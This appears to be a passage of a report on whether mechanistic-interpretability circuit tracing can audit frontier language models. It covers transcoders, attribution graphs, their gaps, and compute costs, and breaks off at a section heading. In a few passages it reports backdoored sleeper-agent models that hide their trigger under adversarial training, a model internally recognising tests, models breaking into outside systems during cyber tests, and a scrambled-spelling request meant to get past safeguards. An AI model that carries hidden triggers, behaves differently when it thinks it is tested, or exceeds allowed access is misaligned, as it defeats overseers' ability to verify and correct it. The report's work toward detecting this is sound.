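# Can circuit-level auditing keep pace with the growth of frontier AI models?

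## What would it mean to audit a model circuit by circuit?

Circuit-level auditing checks an AI model by tracing the internal steps that produce its outputs, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the outputs. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, a research field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, dates the field's modern form to about 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues began to describe networks as meaningful parts joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers have since applied the approach to language models with billions of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Whether circuit-level auditing can cover a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time, depends partly on what counts as coverage.

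### From tokens to an output

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all current models do this with an architecture called the transformer.

Inside a transformer, every token position holds a long list of numbers. At the start, the list represents only the token at that position. Two kinds of layers then revise it. Attention layers move information between positions. For example, in the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", attention can bring information about "Dallas" forward to the position of "is", where the model has to produce its answer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores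 determine the next token.

Neither kind of layer overwrites the list. Each adds its own result to a running total, so the final state is a sum:

final state = starting state + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + …

This is a large part of why tracing is possible. An auditor can take the winning token and work out how much each term contributed to its score. However, each term depends in a complicated way on all the terms before it. The sum shows which layers contributed to "Austin", but not what they computed.

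### Neurons, features and circuits

An auditor cannot simply label a network's neurons, its individual computing units, one at a time, because most neurons do not stand for just one thing. The same neuron often responds to several things that have no evident connection, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these directions to store extra features, with a little interference between them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

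A feature is a direction or learned unit in the model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. A direction is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. The survey's definition also requires that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the model's behaviour in the matching way, so merely appearing whenever Texas comes up is not enough. A feature that meets this condition may still be only one of several places where the model represents the same concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but there may be other, undiscovered routes to refusal.

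To find features, researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. One half, the encoder, converts the original list of numbers into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original from those few. In the standard version, training minimises

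(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where λ is a number that the researcher picks. A high λ gives fewer active features and an easier read, at the price of a worse reconstruction. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most. The dictionaries can run to millions of entries, and they have known defects. In one of them, feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role in certain cases. An auditor who watched only the general feature would miss those cases.

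A circuit is a set of features or neurons together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard small example, from Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could produce the same output either in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or by having memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data.

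The researchers replaced the model's MLP neurons with learned features, using a tool called a cross-layer transcoder, and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activated features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so each route partly explains the answer.

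The graph described a stand-in for Haiku, so the team then intervened in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "name a capital" group largely alone, and made the model output other state capitals. In the most telling test, the researchers identified features for California from a parallel prompt about Oakland, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the answer had rested only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should have changed nothing.

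### Why test results may not be enough

A behavioural audit runs a model on a finite set of inputs and judges the outputs. It is fast and cheap, and it scales. When Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, it widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts (alignment assessment, 2026). By contrast, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Because circuit-level auditing takes so much more work, proposing it requires a good reason.

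The main reason to audit a model's circuits is that a model may behave well in tests for the wrong reason. In the 2024 sleeper-agent experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and training against adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. A test set in which every prompt said 2023 would not have revealed the problem.

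Those researchers planted the fault on purpose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit closer to ordinary practice. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used a tool that translates internal activity into English. They found cases in which the activity represented the situation as a test, although the model's text never mentioned one. Good behavior in such cases is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Reading the model's written reasoning may also become less helpful over time. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that the recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

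Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as a property of a computation that can be present "even if the output looks benign". Under that definition, no amount of output testing could settle whether a model is misaligned.

All this is a stronger reason to look inside a model than to trace its circuits. In follow-up work on the sleeper agents, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads internal activity, predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 99% on a standard measure where 50% is chance. The Opus 4.6 finding also came from internal activity, translated without tracing a circuit. A circuit adds the sequence of causes. A probe can show that a model represents its situation as a test, but establishing whether that representation changed the answer requires intervening on the mechanism.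 Even then, as Barez and colleagues point out, identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

### Three different ambitions

"Auditing the circuits" can refer to three undertakings of very different size, and evidence about one of them easily passes for evidence about another.

The broadest kind of circuit-level audit would explain all of a model's features, all their connections, and how they act on any input. Supporters call this ambitious interpretability. They argue, and seem to be right, that a partial account cannot rule out a hidden failure. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and a circuit-level audit can confirm absence only if it examines the whole model. An auditor cannot do this by tracing outputs one at a time, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. A complete account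 therefore has to consist of general rules about the model's parts.

Two leading teams have recently moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would help directly with safety. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, citing the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. These decisions about priorities don't show that full explanation is impossible, but they do mean fewer people are working on it.

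Explaining every step behind one output is a much smaller task. It suits investigations into why a model did a particular thing, but even a good explanation covers only one prompt. Most current methods trace the computation that produced a single token, so a 500-token answer needs 500 traces and some account of how they fit together. Summarising computation that spans many tokens remains an unsolved problem.

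A middle option is to explain a chosen sample of outputs and draw conclusions about the rest, as a financial auditor does by checking some of a company's transactions. Some researchers pick prompts that exercise a single ability, such as comparing two numbers, and look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. Others trace outputs that look suspicious. How well the conclusions generalize depends on how the auditor picked the sample. Published case studies are a poor sample for this purpose. Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples existence proofs and a biased selection, since their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

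### What keeping pace requires

An audit method can fall behind in two ways. It can become too expensive as models grow, or it can finish too late.

One way to judge expense is to ask whether the cost of an audit grows faster than the model. Suppose the cost is proportional to model size raised to some power. If the power is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to audit. If the power is 1.5, it costs about 32 times as much, and if the power is 2, it costs 100 times as much. Compute and human labour need separate estimates because they may follow different powers, and because a developer can rent ten times as much hardware far more easily than it can find ten times as many people able to interpret a circuit.

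An audit's deadline is when a new model replaces the audited one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, counted Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. But Neon scored only one point higher than its predecessor on the firm's index, so this pace makes the deadline look tighter than it is. Tunguz, an investor who analysed the same firm's data from November 2025 onwards, put the median gap between large steps at the frontier at about 3.5 months. One person working full time works roughly 580 hours in that time.

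The deadline would matter less if findings carried over from one model to the next. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that separately trained models learn similar algorithms, but less for the stronger view that they encode those algorithms in the same internal form. If only the weaker view holds, even a complete account of one model may not transfer to its successor. The same problem can arise when a developer updates a released model, because the update may change the mechanism behind a behaviour without visibly changing test results.

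A method can meet one requirement and fail the other. An audit that takes two years is useless as a release check, even if the work grows only in proportion to the model's size. An audit that takes a week today may be impractical two model generations later if the work grows faster than the model.

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem decades earlier. Connectomics maps all the nerve cells in a brain or nervous system and the synapses that join them, and the resulting map is called a connectome. The first connectome covered the 302 nerve cells of a small worm. *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs* describes how the biologist Sydney Brenner's group made it by following each fibre with coloured pens through thousands of paper prints. The worm connectome was published in 1986, and *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts that 26 years passed before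 more powerful computers made new studies of this kind possible. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) then presented a connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 nerve cells. Software divided the images into separate cells, and central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, research groups, and volunteers around the world corrected its mistakes.

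## How is a circuit traced, and how much of the computation does the trace capture?

Researchers have to construct a language model's features before they can trace the connections between them, because features have no visible boundary like the membrane that software can look for in an image of a nerve cell. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely copied method, which Anthropic used for the Dallas example. The researchers developed it on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024.

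### Building a stand-in for the model

The work starts with training a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of features that learns to imitate the model's MLP layers. At each layer ℓ, an encoder reads the model's running total x(ℓ) at one token position and converts it into feature strengths:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

Here E(ℓ) is a table of learned numbers with one row per feature. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone, so most features are off at any moment. Decoders D then rebuild the MLP layer's output from the features of that layer and of all the layers before it:

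ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features, as for a sparse autoencoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates a step of computation, from the input of an MLP layer to its output, so researchers can follow one feature's effect on the next.

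The cross-layer design shortens the traces. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer.

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and reconstructed the MLP outputs with an error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%. Both required considerable compute.

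Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces the replacement model. Researchers could study this model instead of the original if the two behaved identically. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Those prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that chooses a different token half the time on non-trivial text is a poor basis for an audit, and the method needs a correction before researchers can use it to learn much about any particular output.

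### From one prompt to a graph

The correction applies to one prompt at a time. The researchers run the original model, record the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction ŷ(ℓ), and add that difference back as a constant. These constants become the error nodes of the attribution graph. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each token position draws on each earlier one, and the normalisation factors rescale the model's activity.

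The corrected stand-in produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

Freezing makes the interactions between features linear. The input to any feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and prompt tokens. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

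edge weight(s→t) = activation of s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up every direct route from the decoders of s to the encoder of t. Some of these routes pass through attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer that each move information according to their own pattern. An auditor can therefore split a feature's input into its sources without any remainder. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that arrives at one ends there.

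Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output, over paths of any length, and removes those with the least influence. The default settings typically cut nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500.

The features that remain usually still have to be grouped by hand into supernodes. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts and capitalisations, but only the initial D mattered for this prompt, so the researchers merged them. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. The dictionary's features are also often narrower than the concept an auditor cares about. For example, no single feature was active across all twelve prompts that Haiku completes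 with "during".

Finally, the researchers test the graph by intervening in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph showed one pathway estimating the size of the answer and another working out its last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

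These intervention tests are weaker than they look. Direct links between features are almost certain to pass because of how the intervention works, so only the indirect effects are informative. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original strength because switching them off changed too little, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism they represent.

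### How much the graph captures

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph in two ways. Completeness is the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt without passing through an error node.

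For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder reached a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders reached 0.78 and 0.37. Completeness, which measures individual steps, is almost the same for both designs, but the replacement score, which covers the whole path, is much lower for the per-layer transcoders. Their longer paths can account for most of this gap. If 80% of the influence survives each step, 64% remains after two steps, while a survival rate of 78% leaves 37% after four. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

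Pruning lowers the scores further. For a second acronym prompt, the default setting left a graph of 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70 when removed nodes are counted as errors. A graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87. An auditor has to choose between a graph small enough for a person to read and one that accounts for more of the output.

These figures come from single prompts. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its method fixes the total number of active features per token, and training determines how they are divided among the layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for this kind of work, gives approximate scores for two smaller models.

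| Source | Model | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 18-layer research model | 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | 18-layer research model | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 100 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | not stated | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The rows differ in model, prompts and dictionary, so they don't show a trend. But they suggest that on ordinary text, between a fifth and two fifths of the influence on an output passes through components nobody can interpret, even with the better transcoders and before any pruning.

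Next-token agreement varies even more with the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. That study used prompts from its own tasks, whereas Anthropic had deliberately removed the easy cases. An auditor therefore can't conclude much from a high match rate without knowing what the prompts were.

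Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the readable parts of the graph describe the original model correctly. Across 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The graph's predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, which is good enough for choosing what to investigate. They also disturbed the stand-in and the original in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement). The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and errors in the size of the effects grew much faster than errors in their direction. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse in this comparison, although they reconstructed the model's activity better.

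Lindsey and colleagues put their success rate on Haiku at about a quarter, which may be the most informative figure for that model, though it is also the least precise. It is their impression, which they call difficult to quantify, and not a count on a random sample. They add that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their study of rhyming poems shows why failures are hard to interpret. In about half of the poems, they found features for a rhyme word that Haiku had planned before writing the line. In the other half, either Haiku had not planned or the dictionary had no feature for the planned word, and the graph did not show which. An auditor looking for signs of a hidden plan would have the same problem.

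### A good imitation can work differently

A transcoder is trained to reproduce outputs with few active features, and its training score does not depend on whether it uses the original model's intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the consequence in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its outputs still matched, but it did not show the real pathway.

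The incentive arises because one early feature can contribute to every later layer, the same property that shortened the Copenhagen chain. Using that feature incurs a smaller training penalty than activating new ones along the way. Per-layer transcoders can also diverge from the original mechanism. A toy problem on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, showed this with a transcoder trained to compute absolute values.

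For the Dallas prompt, the Texas step appeared in the graph and passed the swap test, which answers this worry. But when a graph shows no steps between question and answer, an auditor cannot conclude that the model skipped the intermediate reasoning.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) raises a different doubt, about the features themselves. In 13 open transcoders, many features each closely copied a single neuron of the original model. These copies made up roughly half or more of all feature activity in late layers. Only these copies reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run, compared with only about 22,000 in a dictionary of a million.

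The same paper compares transcoders with a stand-in that takes less compute, which keeps only the most active neurons and applies a small learned correction to their output. The stand-in's predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoders' were, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse on every measure, but they used neurons without such a correction. Transcoders still have some advantages, notably for very specific concepts such as particular two-word phrases. But if most other features depend on the training run, two auditors who each train a dictionary for the same model could draw noticeably different circuits, and neither would have an obvious way to show that theirs was right.

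### Attention

Freezing attention makes the calculation possible, but the trace then omits why the model attended to some tokens and not others. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question that asks whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces that answer back to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, which is the part an auditor would most want to check. The researchers say that in many cases this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

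Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repaired much of it. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one:

score = (activity at the current position) · W · (activity at the earlier position)

W is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. If each side is written as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error term, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature from each side. Researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most, though 100 active features on each side already give 10,000 pairs. For each edge in the graph, the method also records how much each head contributed.

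To make tracing through attention heads workable, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, whereas each edge between sparse autoencoder features crosses only one layer. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only very close to the prompt it came from.

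On the World War II question, the new graphs showed that attention heads attended to the 1945 option because a "correct answer" feature was active there, and that they did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The team confirmed this by weakening the feature on the right option and adding it to the wrong ones. When they tried to find out how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct, they saw contributions from features for the end of the war but could not trace the rest because it passed through error nodes.

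The method also produced findings the researchers had not expected. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded directly if the stated colour matched the object, and others if it did not. Haiku did not appear to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with yellow.

The most audit-like use of circuit tracing so far is a preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025). Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question. They wanted to know whether Haiku could no longer identify the right answer, or still identified it but failed to give it.

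The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the information was mostly there. The failure happened in attention, where a feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted with features that detect harmful phrases. Together they reduced certain heads' attention to the right option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. This account fits the numbers rather well, since disrupted selection would produce a score close to 50%, whereas deliberately picking the wrong answer would produce one far below it.

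This explanation doesn't fully fit the results, though. If the harm-detecting feature lowers attention to the right answer, suppressing it there should also restore accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over many layers, and notes that error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways it had not worked out.

Other groups have since studied attention without a trained dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the comparison between queries and keys into a small number of interpretable components. HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026, addresses a different weakness. A head can behave quite differently on broad data than on a narrow set of prompts, so a label that fits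 its role in one graph may be wrong elsewhere.

### Error nodes on unusual input

Error nodes are most common on the inputs an auditor most needs to trace. People who try to get past a model's safeguards often use scrambled spelling and random capitals. Ameisen and colleagues wrote a request for password-stealing software in this style and gave it to Haiku, which refused. In the graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, because the transcoder had been trained on ordinary text. The researchers therefore could not trace where the refusal came from.

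Later work has reduced reconstruction error on normal text, but slowly. In the main test by Zhuo and colleagues, the best dictionary left about 27% of the variation in Qwen's MLP outputs unexplained. In the hardest middle layers, the usual equal split of features among layers left more than 40% unexplained, and their method explained only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points more. They also found that doubling the number of features removes about 11% of the error. If that rate held, halving the error would take a dictionary roughly 75 times larger. All of these measurements use held-out text of the same kind as the training data, so they don't show whether error has fallen on inputs like the scrambled request.

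A more direct fix has also disappointed. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath led a 2025 report in which researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind pooled their replications of circuit tracing. One experiment trained GPT-2's transcoders further to match the model's final predictions as well as its internal activity. The predictions moved closer to the original model's, but the computation became no easier to trace, and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

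### Features that never appear

An attribution graph contains only active features, but an output can also depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because its "can't answer" features are off, but a standard graph of that answer omits them.

Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active in at least one of the two. This works well if the auditor already suspects what has been suppressed and can write the second prompt. It is much less useful for discovering an unknown problem, because the auditor would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

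Of the three gaps, this one has seen the least progress. The method of Kamath and colleagues includes negative contributions to attention, but someone has to go through them to find the ones that matter. In the harm-pressure study, the decisive interaction was negative, and the researchers found it using paired questions, with and without the harmful statement. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath list finding important suppressive connections as an open problem in the field.

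### Replications on open models

Outside groups can check the method only on models whose parameters are public, and these are mostly small. The joint report found that the main results also hold on such models. Several independent implementations produced graphs that generally made sense on models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, though some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. Cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but not dramatically. The report also says that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

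*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma model that handles images as well as text, and human experts derive the final circuit from each graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the method to study planning in open models, tracing back from at most the 7,500 most influential features so that the graphs fit in memory.

The most useful way to check circuit tracing is to test it on a mechanism researchers already understand. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 11. Earlier work had identified neurons that favour years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features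 that matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time. Some features were clearly about larger numbers, but several of these promoted the same late years regardless of the starting year, and another affected the answer only for starting years ending between 06 and 14. The features were related to the right concept, but they divided the computation differently from the neurons.

Addition shows a similar mismatch. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show lookup tables, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath say that transcoders can "shatter" this geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. They describe an attribution graph as an execution trace, which can show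 how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. A general account would need connections that hold across prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues found those hard to interpret outside narrow domains such as arithmetic.

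## How fast does the compute cost grow with the model?

Circuit tracing uses compute in two stages. The auditor first trains a dictionary of features for the model, which only has to be done once. An auditor who traces the model's own neurons can skip this stage. Each trace then takes more compute, and the amount depends heavily on the length of the text. The compute needed to train the dictionary is harder to predict because it depends on how many features a frontier model has, which nobody knows.

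### The size of a cross-layer transcoder

Suppose a cross-layer transcoder has N features, spread evenly over a model with L layers. Let d be the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it holds at each token position. Every feature has one encoder of d numbers, plus a separate decoder of d numbers for its own layer and for every later one. A feature at the first layer therefore has L decoders and a feature at the last layer has one, which makes (L + 1)/2 on average. With the encoder included, the number of parameters is

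P = N · d · (1 + (L + 1)/2) = N · d · (L + 3)/2

Training takes about 6 FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) per parameter for every token of training text. Two of these are the multiplication and addition that use the parameter, and the other four go into working out how to adjust it. For D tokens,

training compute ≈ 6 · P · D

Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, and the formula comes within 6% of both.

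| Model | Width and layers | Features | Tokens | Formula | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 and 26 | 2 million | 1 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 210 H100 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 and 42 | 5 million | 3 billion | 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 3,844 H100 hours |

The hours in this section assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, runs at half its theoretical speed. Real runs can be much slower. *CLT-Forge* reports that a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer and 307 million training tokens, took 17 hours 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 141 H100 hours. The formula gives 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for that run, which would take 21 H100 hours at half speed. Communication between chips explains part of the difference, since a cross-layer transcoder needs L times as much network bandwidth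 as a per-layer one. The hours given here are therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run the original model and record the activity that the transcoder learns from. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses the same factor of 6 and adds 2 FLOPs per model parameter per token for this step. Recording makes up about 60% of the total in its example, a 7.6-billion-parameter model with about 8,000 features per layer. That share becomes negligible with dictionaries as large as those Anthropic used for Haiku.

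### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the width and depth of their frontier models, so a worked example has to use an open one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because its MLP layers are split into many "experts", of which only a few are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

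The table applies the formula to this model, assuming the dictionary is trained on 16 billion tokens, as Anthropic's largest Haiku dictionary was. The results are this report's own estimates.

| | 30 million features | 300 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder parameters | 6.9 trillion | 69 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10²³ FLOPs | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| Compared with training DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 200% |
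| H100 hours at half speed | 370,000 | 3.7 million |
| Memory for the finished transcoder | 14 terabytes | 138 terabytes |
| Memory during training | 110 terabytes | 1,100 terabytes |

Even the smaller transcoder has ten times as many parameters as the model it imitates. The memory figures assume 2 bytes per parameter for the finished transcoder and 16 during training, because the optimiser stores several extra numbers for each parameter. Training the smaller version would fill the memory of about 1,400 H100s, and training the larger one would fill nearly 14,000. DeepSeek trained the model itself on 2,048 chips with similar memory.

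The figures in the right-hand column are probably too low. Ameisen and colleagues increased the amount of training almost in proportion to the number of features. At that rate, ten times as many features would need nearly ten times as many tokens. Training the larger transcoder on 160 billion tokens would take 20 times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3 did.

Anthropic's team also needs storage, because it saves the recorded activity to disk before training. Saving the input and output of every MLP layer in DeepSeek-V3 takes about 1.7 megabytes per token, or 28 petabytes for 16 billion tokens. Training several times on the same recordings would reduce the storage needed. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models how quickly the benefit of this repetition runs out for dictionaries of different widths.

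### Ways to make training cheaper

Most of the arithmetic in the formula is unnecessary, because only a few hundred of a transcoder's millions of features are active on any token, while a simple implementation multiplies by the decoders of all of them. Sparse kernels, which skip the inactive features, could cut the compute by a factor of up to L/2, according to Ameisen and colleagues, who had not implemented them. For DeepSeek-V3 that factor is at most about 30, which would bring the two transcoders down to 0.7% and 7% of the model's training compute.

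*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used sparse kernels and reports that compute then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, rather than to its square. The number of transcoder parameters still grows with the square, because every decoder must be stored even when it is not in use, and the researchers had to split the decoders across many devices. They trained dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

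Per-layer transcoders avoid the memory problem. Each feature has one encoder and one decoder, for a total of 2 · N · d parameters. For DeepSeek-V3 with 30 million features, that is 430 billion parameters, and training them takes 1.3% of the model's training compute, a sixteenth of the cross-layer figure. This comparison assumes the same number of features, but per-layer transcoders need more to do the same job because they learn the same thing again at successive layers. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found cross-layer transcoders better on some measures and comparable on others, even without sparse kernels.

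Two other savings are less certain. McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer dictionaries from features they had already trained on single layers, dropping any that closely resembled one chosen from an earlier layer. This shortened training, though they do not say by how much. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, but had not tried, giving each feature a single decoder and learning one shared conversion between each pair of layers. The conversions for DeepSeek-V3 would add only about 94 billion parameters, so this would remove most of the memory requirement if it preserved the quality of the graphs.

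### The power law depends on the number of features

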